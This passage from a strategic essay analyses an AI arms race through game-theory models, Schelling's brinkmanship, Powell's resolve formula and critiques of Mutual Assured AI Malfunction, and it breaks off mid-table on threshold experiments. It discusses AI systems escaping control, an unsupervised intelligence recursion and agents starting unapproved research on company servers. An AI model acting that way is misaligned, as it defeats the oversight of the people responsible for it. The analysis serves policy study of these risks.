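The models disagree mainly about what a state achieves by holding back.

| Model | If the rival races anyway, does restraint lower the risk? | Can mutual restraint last? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, if the careful team still wins | Full precautions can, if skill matters enough |
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Yes, if the danger outweighs the gain from speed |
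| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, a little | Yes, if a catastrophe is bad enough |
| Tan | No | Not in a race already under way |

Tan and Abraham and colleagues agree that a state can't protect itself by holding back while its rival races. In the worked example, too, the risk of catastrophe barely affects the choice once the rival is sure to advance. Matching the rival is better by 10 points at a risk of 0.5%, and by 9 points at a risk of 9.5%. Unlike Tan, Abraham and colleagues also ask what a state should do if its rival might hold back. If the rival does hold back, the whole risk counts against advancing, because a lone advance creates a risk that would not otherwise exist. Tan accepts that cooperation can be stable before a race begins, but argues that the AI race has already begun.

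The dispute is partly about whether the rival's next move is already settled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it isn't, because racing makes the rival more likely to race. This can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma. They represent the case for racing with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. If racing made it certain that the rival would race too, it would yield 2, and restraint would be the better choice if it had more than a two-thirds chance of keeping the rival from racing. The rival would have to notice the restraint and have time to respond.

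In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint helps even against a rival that is certain to race, because the careful state may still win. When the states are equal and uncertainty is low, a state that pauses alone wins 18% of the time, which reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. This small reduction makes pausing alone rational when *C* is high.

Restraint would help much more if every project added its own danger. If each state's system in the worked example could escape control independently, and both states crossed the threshold at a 9.5% risk each, the combined risk would be 18%. A state that followed its rival would then have an expected payoff of −141 instead of −59, and it would hold whatever the rival did. The assurance game almost disappears, because both states advance regardless when the risk per step is below 0.94% and hold regardless when it is above 0.95%.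 Trust between rivals therefore matters most if one uncontrolled system is enough to ruin everyone and a second would make little difference. This condition fits a takeover by superintelligence reasonably well, but it fits gradual dependence on AI poorly, because a country that keeps human officials and working fallbacks protects at least some of its own control.

A state may also believe that its own victory would lower the risk. Tan calls the extra incentive from this belief the "saviour premium" and finds that it grows with the size of the catastrophe. In the example with a cost of 10 and a possible loss of 1,000, a state that thought its system was 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 89% would want to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Both states can hold this belief at once, and a frightening accident would then make each more eager to deploy first.

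### What rivals should know about each other

Information can help or harm, depending on what it is about. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2 take full precautions if nobody knows anyone's skill. If each team learns its own skill, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%, because teams that know they are weak cut corners. If each also learns the other's skill, the chance rises to 42%, because the leader can see when a rival is close behind.

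*The Manhattan Trap* and Abraham and colleagues call for states to learn more about their rivals' conduct rather than their skill. In an assurance game, inspection needn't be perfect, since restraint is the better choice as long as the rival is likely enough to comply. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to detect, because it would need enormous data centres and would be separate from the AI already in use across the economy. Better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make detection harder.

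In practice, an inspection that confirms a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also reveal how good the permitted ones are. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from deployment, since each can see that it has time. Near deployment, it could intensify the race, because a state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. Inspectors would therefore have to report violations early enough for the other side to respond without racing.

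## Racing as a competition in taking risks

In the game models, danger is only a drawback of racing, but a state can also use it to put pressure on a rival. If a disaster would ruin both, the state more willing to risk it may be able to make the other back down. Nuclear strategists worked out how during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other but not survive doing so.

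### Rocking the boat

A threat that would be suicide to carry out is hard to believe. Henry Kissinger made this objection to American nuclear strategy in 1957, as the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) how states could still pressure each other without either choosing disaster. One of them only has to do something that makes disaster more likely and that it can't fully control. If it sends troops into a disputed city, for instance, a nervous commander might open fire or a radar operator might believe a false alarm. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

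In Schelling's simplest example, two people are in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the other has a good reason to row, because the boat may capsize even though neither of them wants it to. Talking about the risk isn't enough to persuade the other to row, so the first has to put the boat in real danger.

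Schelling imagined the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. Two rivals are roped together on it, and neither knows exactly how dangerous the next step is. They can slip despite their best efforts, so every step down endangers both, and one can put pressure on the other by moving down. If the brink were a cliff edge, as people often imagine, a climber could stand safely at the edge and decide whether to jump, and moving closer would put no pressure on the other, who knows that nobody will jump.

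Brinkmanship therefore needs a risk that can rise gradually. A state might accept a 1% chance of disaster each week to win a dispute, though it would never accept certain disaster. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain that a threat should also be no bigger than necessary, because it can fail and the state may then have to carry it out, or the disaster can happen by accident.

### Who gives way

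The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run if doing so were sure to win the dispute. Suppose winning is worth *w*, giving in costs *s* and disaster costs *d*. Running a risk *r* is worthwhile as long as

(1 − *r*)*w* − *rd* ≥ −*s*,

so the largest acceptable risk is

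*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

The two states in this invented example differ only in how much they would mind giving in.

| State | Value of winning | Cost of giving in | Cost of disaster | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 1,000 | 5.9% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.9% |

If both states know that A is more resolute than B, B gives in at once and there is no crisis. A would outlast B, so by holding out B would only run a risk before giving in anyway. B doesn't need to know exactly how resolute A is.

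Crises happen when the states don't know which of them is more resolute. Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks. Each state decides how high it will let the risk go, and the higher bidder wins, but both run the risk at which the lower bidder drops out. States tend to bid cautiously. In one of Powell's examples, each state sees an even chance that the other's resolve, meaning the risk it would accept for certain victory, is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then lets the risk rise to only about 1.5%, because holding out longer makes victory more likely but never certain.

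*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) found, in an earlier model, that the most resolute state may lose, and that a state can even become less likely to win as its resolve grows. Correcting the states' misperceptions could also make a crisis less stable. Resolve is therefore a good guide to which state will yield when the balance of resolve is obvious, but a poorer one in the uncertain cases that produce crises.

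### AI releases as steps down the slope

If the risk of losing control of AI rises gradually, a state could use its own AI programme to pressure a rival by raising the risk to both. Suppose state A lets its leading company cut safety testing from three months to one, and each model released this way adds a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe for both A and its rival, B. A offers to restore full testing if B lifts its export controls on chips. B would accept the risk from at most five such releases to be sure of winning this dispute, and A would accept the risk from at most twelve. If both know this, B lifts the controls before the first release.

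A known threshold is much closer to the cliff edge than to the slope, and it leaves the states little to bargain with. Below the threshold, shorter tests don't bring a catastrophe closer, so B has no reason to offer A concessions to stop. The danger lies in the single move of crossing it. If that move carried a 9.5% risk, as in the earlier payoff example, the risk would exceed both states' resolve, and neither could credibly threaten to make the move.

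There is an exception when a government doesn't fully control its own AI projects. A company might cross the line without permission, or its AI agents might start research that nobody had approved. Working just below the line would then risk crossing it, and a rival might make concessions to stop that work.

Rivals can again bargain over risk if nobody knows where the threshold is. Each step then looks slightly risky, as in the payoff example, even if only one of them could be fatal. Schelling's climbers are in much the same position, since they can't see where the ground will give way. But the pressure depends on what each side believes, so A's hasty releases won't frighten B if B is convinced that the threshold is still far away.

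### Where the comparison breaks down

According to Powell, brinkmanship requires that both states think disaster is worse than giving in, and that their actions can raise the risk of disaster. An AI race could meet both conditions and still differ from a nuclear crisis in important ways.

Unlike the risk in brinkmanship, AI risk is mostly a by-product, since a government that speeds up AI development usually wants better AI rather than to frighten a rival. This weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because limited wars also have aims of their own, and Schelling recognised that a shared risk can deter people even if nobody created it for that purpose. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) analyses a trade-off in which using more military power also raises the nuclear risk. A sharper trade-off makes very violent conflict less likely but lower-level conflict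 more likely. If something similar holds for AI, states that fear losing control might avoid large leaps in development but compete harder in small steps.

A much more important difference is that a state gains from racing even if its rival doesn't yield. The person rocking the boat gets nothing from the rocking itself and can stop once the other starts to row. A state that cuts safety tests gets better AI sooner, so it may keep racing after its rival has conceded, in which case conceding wouldn't have made the rival any safer.

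This can reverse the result of the numerical example. Suppose B expects A to run a further 5% risk after winning, whereas B would stop if it won. B's average loss from giving in rises from 10 to 59.5 (95% of 10 plus 5% of 1,000), and its resolve rises from 2.9% to 7.8%, which is higher than A's. To get B to give in, A would need to promise credibly to stop after winning, and B would need some way to check that A had stopped.

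Governments may also fail to notice the risk. Both people in a boat can feel it rocking, but a government might not learn for months that a foreign company had shortened its tests, and neither side could measure how much danger this added. A state practising brinkmanship wants its rival to think the danger is high, whereas an AI company wants customers and regulators to think it is low. If neither government notices the risk, it endangers both without giving either any influence.

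Leaders can, however, feel pressure from dangers that don't exist. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection whose essays disagree about several dangers of the race, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A state might attack a rival's project because it wrongly feared that the project was about to make the state's own nuclear weapons useless.

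Finally, an AI race may last much longer than a crisis, because it has no single demand that a rival could meet and no obvious finish. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days, and the Soviet Union could end it by removing its missiles. The length matters because risk accumulates. A 1% risk each week adds up to about 2% over two weeks, but to about 65% over two years.

States might respond by trying to shorten the dangerous period. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models conventional wars that are more likely to turn nuclear the longer they last. States then have a reason to fight more decisively, which Schram suggests may help explain why the Soviet Union suppressed the Hungarian revolution so forcefully in 1956. The equivalent in AI would be to develop it faster so that the dangerous period ends sooner.

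Sarah Kreps makes a related argument for speed in the same collection as Mueller. She thinks the main danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, in which states can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, however, thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security.

They could both be right, because they address different risks. Governments can misjudge each other in any month, so a shorter race gives them fewer chances for error. But if each advance in AI carries a risk of losing control, hurrying doesn't reduce that risk and would probably increase it, because developers would have less time for testing. A shorter race could therefore make war less likely and loss of control more likely.

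The comparison with brinkmanship is therefore weak for a race in which nobody is demanding anything. It would be much stronger if governments began withholding safety measures to win concessions, for example by refusing to adopt a testing standard until a rival lifted its export controls. Ferguson compares today's "two barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers, with the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and recommends a quick move to détente based on AI arms control. That recommendation doesn't depend on the AI race being brinkmanship, since states can have reason to limit a shared danger even if neither is using it as a threat.

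### How much risk a state would accept

"Better dead than Red" was a Cold War slogan of people who thought communist rule would be worse than nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race could reason the same way, and accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed intolerable.

Powell's formula shows how extreme this position is. If giving in is as bad as disaster, *s* equals *d* and resolve is 100%, so no risk is too high. But the slogan depends on the assumption that caution makes defeat certain. Suppose restraint has only a one-in-five chance of leading to subordination to a rival, which is as bad as disaster. The expected loss from restraint is then 200 instead of 1,000, and resolve falls to about 22%. The state would still accept an enormous risk, but not an unlimited one, and better intelligence about the rival could reduce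 it further.

The usual contrast is a story about Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton supposedly decided to continue the project only if the chance of this was below about three in a million. In Powell's terms, this limit means the difference between victory and disaster is more than 300,000 times the difference between victory and defeat.

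The historical evidence for the number is weak. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton, 14 years after the first atomic test. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that Buck had misunderstood and that calculations had shown ignition to be impossible. David Hawkins also described it as impossible in his official history of the laboratory. In a 1946 technical report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy a reaction in the air would release with the energy it would lose. They found that the reaction would not sustain itself, but recommended further work and gave no probability.

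In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton described a stricter rule, that the bomb must never be built unless physicists could firmly establish that it would not ignite the air or the sea. He wrote that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Although he was working on the bomb during a war, his position was the opposite of "Better dead than Red". Compton could ask for near-certainty because physicists could calculate how the atmosphere would behave. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for advanced AI. The 5–10% median estimate from surveys of AI researchers is more than 15,000 times the limit in Buck's article.

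Political leaders have run much larger risks. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President John F. Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Dixit and colleagues fitted numbers to a model of the crisis and concluded that it came very close to the brink of nuclear war. Kennedy's estimate was only an impression, and a nuclear war in 1962 might not have ended humanity, so neither finding shows what risk of extinction a government would accept. But both give reason to doubt that governments would limit that risk to anything like three in a million.

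Protection can also make a state bolder. Powell found that unless missile defences were extremely effective, they could make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because the country would push harder in a crisis. In the numerical example, a defence that prevented 90% of the damage would raise B's resolve from 2.9% to 25%. Backup systems that limited the harm from runaway AI might similarly encourage a government to take more risks. This is a reason for governments to agree on limits as well as build backups.

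A state may also end up running far more risk than it would have accepted at the start. Once B has survived a 2.9% risk, that risk is in the past, and if the stakes are unchanged, B will be willing to run another 2.9% risk to win. Ten such risks add up to a 26% chance of disaster, which B would have refused as a single gamble.

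## Deterrence that depends on a trigger: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Instead of competing with a rival in taking risks, a state could threaten to wreck the rival's AI project. Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in *Time* in 2023, writing that countries which had agreed to halt frontier AI should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. Under a later scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States and China could begin without any agreement. Each would sabotage a rival project that threatened its survival, and each would hold back its own projects because it expected the other to sabotage them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls Yudkowsky's proposal before criticising MAIM.

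### A threat to survival either way

A rival that built a superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system, and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that other states have reason to attack the project in either case, and so don't need to work out whether the rival's safeguards would hold.

Suppose a state would lose 1,000 points if its rival's superintelligence escaped, and 800 if the rival used it to dominate. The state's expected loss is at least 800 points however likely an escape is, so losing 200 points on an attack that was sure to succeed would be worthwhile.

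The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a controlled superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a very advanced AI couldn't reliably disarm a nuclear power, because nobody could rehearse such an attack and the defender could use decoys or keep its launch systems off computer networks. If he is right, the state might lose only 50 from a rival's controlled superintelligence, and attacking would make sense only if the chance of an escape was above about 16%. The state would then have to judge how reckless its rival was being.

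Any attack would have to come early. In a nuclear standoff, Tan notes, a state can wait and still survive, because the missiles it would have left after a first strike deter its rival from launching one. A state that waited while its rival built a superintelligence might have nothing left to retaliate with. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts this contrast, describing MAIM as preemption and comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

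### The ladder and the line

The sabotage would start small. A state already spying on a project might first corrupt its training runs in secret, then attack its computers openly, then destroy its data centres with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an escalation ladder, in which each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

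Their main proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They also argue that people would be most likely to lose control during a recursion, because AIs would be designing their successors with little supervision. A recursion would therefore be a warning sign of both dangers.

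That convenience depends on there being a sharp threshold. The recursion has to begin before the danger does, foreign governments have to be able to see it begin, and it has to last long enough for them to climb the escalation ladder. If risk rises gradually, domination and loss of control may not arrive together. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, said that the gap between two countries' AI matters more than the level either has reached. This is true of domination, but a reckless country could lose control of its AI while only a week ahead of its rival, or while behind.

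The line is also less sharp than it sounds, because Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually accept a slow, supervised recursion. A foreign government would then have to find out whether AI was doing the research, how fast the research was going, and how closely people were watching it.

### Seven conditions

MIRI tests MAIM against seven standard conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems on each, though it thinks the red lines are the main weakness. The middle column of the table gives MIRI's objections, and the last column is an assessment of how each would change if risk were gradual.

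| Condition | MIRI's objection | If risk is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, so ordinary progress leads towards the line | Harder, because danger builds up before the line |
| Others can monitor the line | Developers themselves can't predict abilities well, and abilities can grow after training | Harder, because there is no event to look for |
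| A state can explain the line clearly | The original proposal doesn't define it precisely | Harder, because any line is a chosen point on a slope |
| A state is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it | Easier, because there is time to repeat it |
| It is willing to do so | Open attacks could start a war | Harder, because no single step seems worth a war |
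| The threat outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for world domination | Easier, because each step gains less |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could lead it to gamble | Little change |

The fourth objection draws on Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iranian centrifuges. MIRI says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI chips would be harder to attack in this way because they differ in design, belong to several organisations, and could be switched off when operators noticed something wrong.

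Delays can still add up. If each attack stops work for four months and the rival can attack every six months, a project that needs a year of work takes three years. That might be enough time to improve safeguards, but it probably wouldn't make a determined government give up. (Players in tabletop exercises have tended to settle into this kind of mutual slowdown.)

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its project whether it stops or carries on and is sabotaged. If the project is all it stands to lose, it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow its research. They add that its rival's response could become more severe if it carried on. That would give the state a reason to stop, but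 it would also bring the two countries closer to war.

The target could also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American nuclear policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, but they think a state might take the risk if its rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

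Secrecy makes the credibility problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect one. A state could instead threaten other AI projects, or something unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in, but most governments would see that as blackmail.

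### Weeks or months

MIRI notes that a recursion might run too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion lasting days or weeks is unlikely, since in most projections it would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. The growth models behind the recursion argument mostly support them. On the assumptions used earlier, software would double ten times in about four months to three years, although nobody knows how many doublings a superintelligence would require.

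But a foreign government wouldn't have all that time, because it would first have to notice the recursion and agree on what to do. OpenAI's leaders took more than two months to recognise what agents were doing on their own company's servers. Suppose a government needs five months to be confident that a recursion has begun, two more to agree on a response, and another two at each rung of the ladder to see whether that step has worked.

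| Length of the recursion | Time left to act | Rungs the government could try |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | None | None |
| 9 months | 2 months | 1 |
| 12 months | 5 months | 2 |
| 18 months | 11 months | All 4 |

A government with time for only one or two steps on the escalation ladder might begin with missiles, because if it tried a cyberattack first and that failed, it might be too late to try anything else. A fast recursion would therefore undermine the ladder, which is meant to prevent a war.

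Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if recursive improvement is slow enough, the country behind can stay competitive by copying or stealing the leader's advances, so the leader never gains a decisive advantage and nobody needs to attack it. The fear of domination can therefore support MAIM only if recursion is slow enough to detect and fast enough to be worth stopping.

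### What a foreign government could see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing power than its American competitors. Research is also spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites. Spying on them is provocative, because it can help the spies' own country catch up.

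A state could attack over a false alarm or miss a real threat. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

The size of the stakes makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose American analysts initially see a 5% chance that China has started a recursion. Their methods would detect 80% of real recursions, but would also raise the alarm over 10% of harmless projects. After an alarm, the chance that the recursion is real is

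(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 30%.

If the United States would lose 1,000 points from an unopposed recursion and 200 from stopping it, an attack is worthwhile whenever the chance that the recursion is real is above 20%. Here the chance is 30%, so the United States would attack, even though seven in ten such attacks would hit a harmless project. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, about four in five attacks would hit a real recursion.

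China could do the same calculation and decide to strike first. Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause hasty attacks, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which they say would create that pressure with or without MAIM. They have a point, but governments following MAIM would still be acting on poor evidence.

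### When there is no event to respond to

Speeding up research one step at a time would give a rival little to react to. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney raise it as an objection to MAIM, as does MIRI. The steps can also be hard to tell apart. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's research had recently sped up. A foreign intelligence service trying to decide whether Anthropic had crossed a line would know much less.

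A gradual approach to superintelligence also changes when an attack would make sense. Suppose a rival gets there in 20 steps, each of which does a state 10 points of harm. A missile strike would end the project but do the state 50 points of harm. No single step justifies a strike, but all 20 would do 200 points of harm, so a strike is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise finish. The best time to strike is before the first step, when the evidence is weakest, because each further step adds another 10 points of harm. After 15 steps, a strike could prevent only 50 points of harm, so the state would no longer gain anything from it.

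If the same 200 points of harm came from one known step, the state could wait until just before that step to attack and lose nothing by waiting. A state therefore has a reason to be patient if harm comes at a threshold, but to attack early or not at all if harm is gradual.

Smaller attacks avoid this dilemma. If a cyberattack loses the state 5 points and undoes one step, the state can accept that loss after every step. Minor sabotage therefore suits gradual risk much better than the threat of a missile strike does, at least while the losses stay small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could make secret sabotage infeasible, leaving only missile strikes and a dangerously unstable situation. Governments that wanted to keep sabotage possible would have to leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Weaker security would also help criminals steal a model and might help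 a model escape.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve deterrence for the recursion. They discuss dependence on AI, or "erosion of control", under competitiveness, the part of their strategy that deals with national strength and law. A country could let AI run its insurers, hospitals and ministries without ever starting a recursion, and its rivals might even welcome that dependence as a weakness.

Dependence could also make the threat of sabotage less believable. If hospitals and banks ran on the same data centres as AI research, destroying those data centres would look like an attack on the population. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack may seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

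### Ambiguity, early sabotage and earlier lines

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the complaint that MAIM lacks clear red lines by arguing that ambiguity can deter, that early sabotage can show a rival where the limits are, and that verification would let states draw lines well short of a recursion.

Their main example of useful ambiguity is the American power grid. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. But Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same threat as a reason for China *not* to attack American AI projects. A rival also gains little by damaging the grid slightly in peacetime, whereas every small improvement in AI brings profits and military benefits.

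As on Schelling's slope, ambiguity can still deter small steps if each one carries a real risk of attack. If a state gains 5 points from each step and would lose 200 in an attack, it will hold back as long as each step has more than a 2.5% chance of provoking one. At a 2% chance, the state would keep going, and over 20 steps the chance of an attack would reach 33%, so an ambiguous threat that is slightly too weak could be worse than no threat.

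Early sabotage could be a signal. Delaney agrees that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and other small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But sabotage only works as a signal if the target knows that it was sabotaged, by whom and why. Training runs and servers also fail for ordinary reasons, and a company whose run was secretly corrupted might just restart it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who was responsible, which is true if the aim is only to slow a project down. To communicate a limit, the saboteur would have to identify itself, at least privately, and give up much of the protection of secrecy.

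The case for earlier lines is the best of the three. MIRI also recommends them, such as limits on the production of advanced chips or on the amount of computing power gathered in data centres. Chip production and computing power are much easier to monitor than the share of research done by AI, and limiting them leaves more time to respond. But countries would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to reach such limits, because suspicious rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt that nobody could enforce.

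Rival states would still have to agree on inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI, because its military and civilian uses are so similar that inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. That would help with weapons, but a recursion could happen in an ordinary company's data centre.

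### One chance in four

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to restrain the United States in practice. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the one threatening sabotage, and breaks the argument into three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
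- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply how often the argument would fail at each step.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but doesn't delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China does delay American AI, and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |
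| China does delay American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The 17% is the most worrying figure in the table. It means for every three cases in which sabotage makes the United States yield, there are two in which it carries on despite a serious attack. Some of those cases could end in a major war.

These estimates are one researcher's guesses, and they would change depending on whether the risk came at a sharp threshold or gradually. Delaney sees no discrete threshold for superintelligence and calls recursive self-improvement "quite fuzzy and continuous". An obvious threshold would make China more likely to be alarmed and more likely to be willing to act. If those two estimates rose to 90% and 80% and the third stayed at 60%, the combined probability would be 43%. If gradual progress lowered them to 50% and 30%, the combined probability would be 9%.

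The estimates also cover only cases in which China acts. As Delaney acknowledges, the best outcome for MAIM would be for the United States to take the threat seriously enough not to race in the first place. That would require the threat to be widely understood and believed. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this would happen, because each government must be confident that the other takes superintelligence seriously and would act. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

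### Mazarr's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote RAND's critique of MAIM, expects superintelligence to come gradually, through "a thousand incremental steps", and to advance faster in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still have to be tested and new weapons built, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. The main danger would be a growing number of separate harms, such as AI-assisted terrorism and incidents in which AI systems cause damage on their own. The incidents of summer 2026 fit that expectation. Missile strikes on a rival's data centres would do nothing about most of these harms.

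Mazarr therefore proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate on shared dangers. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would strengthen its infrastructure, cyber defences and emergency services, and disperse and protect its data centres so that no surprise attack could succeed.

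This reverses the logic of MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Mazarr argues it is also closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas the central threat in MAIM is a first strike.

Resilience would probably reduce the risk of war and limit the damage from many AI accidents, but it would do much less about the race. Two countries that each invest to keep up with the other are acting like the states in the 20-step example, where each step carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. Better emergency services wouldn't help much if that catastrophe was a permanent loss of control. A rival could also mistake dispersed, hardened data centres for preparations to race, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects too heavily.

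Mazarr admits that the picture could change if a single profound threshold emerged and made one side fear strategic defeat, but he says neither government seems to see such a moment approaching. If that is right, a public doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it is supposed to manage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach that doesn't require a forecast of how AI will develop. It calls for making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

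### Which threats would still work

A government that doesn't yet know whether the risk will rise sharply or gradually doesn't have to choose between MAIM and resilience, but it needs to know which threats would be useless in each case.

| How control could be lost | Deterrence that could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold, with a recursion that lasts a year or more | Threats to sabotage a recursion, starting with the mildest | Foreign governments may not recognise the start |
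| Known threshold, with a recursion that lasts weeks | Enforced limits on chips or data centres, set well in advance | Countries give up useful AI |
| Threshold that nobody can locate | The same early limits | Nobody can say how strict they should be |
| Risk that grows with each advance | Verified limits on computing power, backed by minor sabotage | Rivals are slowed, not stopped |
| Dependence on AI at home | None | Foreign threats don't address the cause |

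Limits on computing power appear in three of the five cases because they don't have to coincide with a natural threshold. A speed limit works similarly. Driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 70 miles an hour, but drivers know when they have exceeded the limit, and the police can measure it. Two states could likewise agree on a specific limit even if the risk rises gradually, and enforce it by threatening sabotage.

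Such a line would have to move, however. If AI software became twice as efficient every six months, a fixed limit on computing power would allow 16 times as much AI work after two years. To hold it steady, the two states would have to halve the limit every six months, and each cut would give them a new reason to quarrel.

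## Experiments with people and war games

The game models predict that rivals will stop short of a danger if they know where it lies, and otherwise continue towards it. Economists have tested a version of this prediction in climate change experiments played for real money. Most groups avoided disaster when they knew where the threshold was, but none did so reliably when its location was very uncertain. War games about AI have more realistic settings, but their designers decide in advance how the danger works.

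### Poker chips and a shared loss

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for a common pool, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member 5 cents, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. The chips stood for the sacrifices countries make to avoid a catastrophe, though nobody told the students this.

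Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The four versions of the game differed in what the students knew.

| What was uncertain | Chips needed | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
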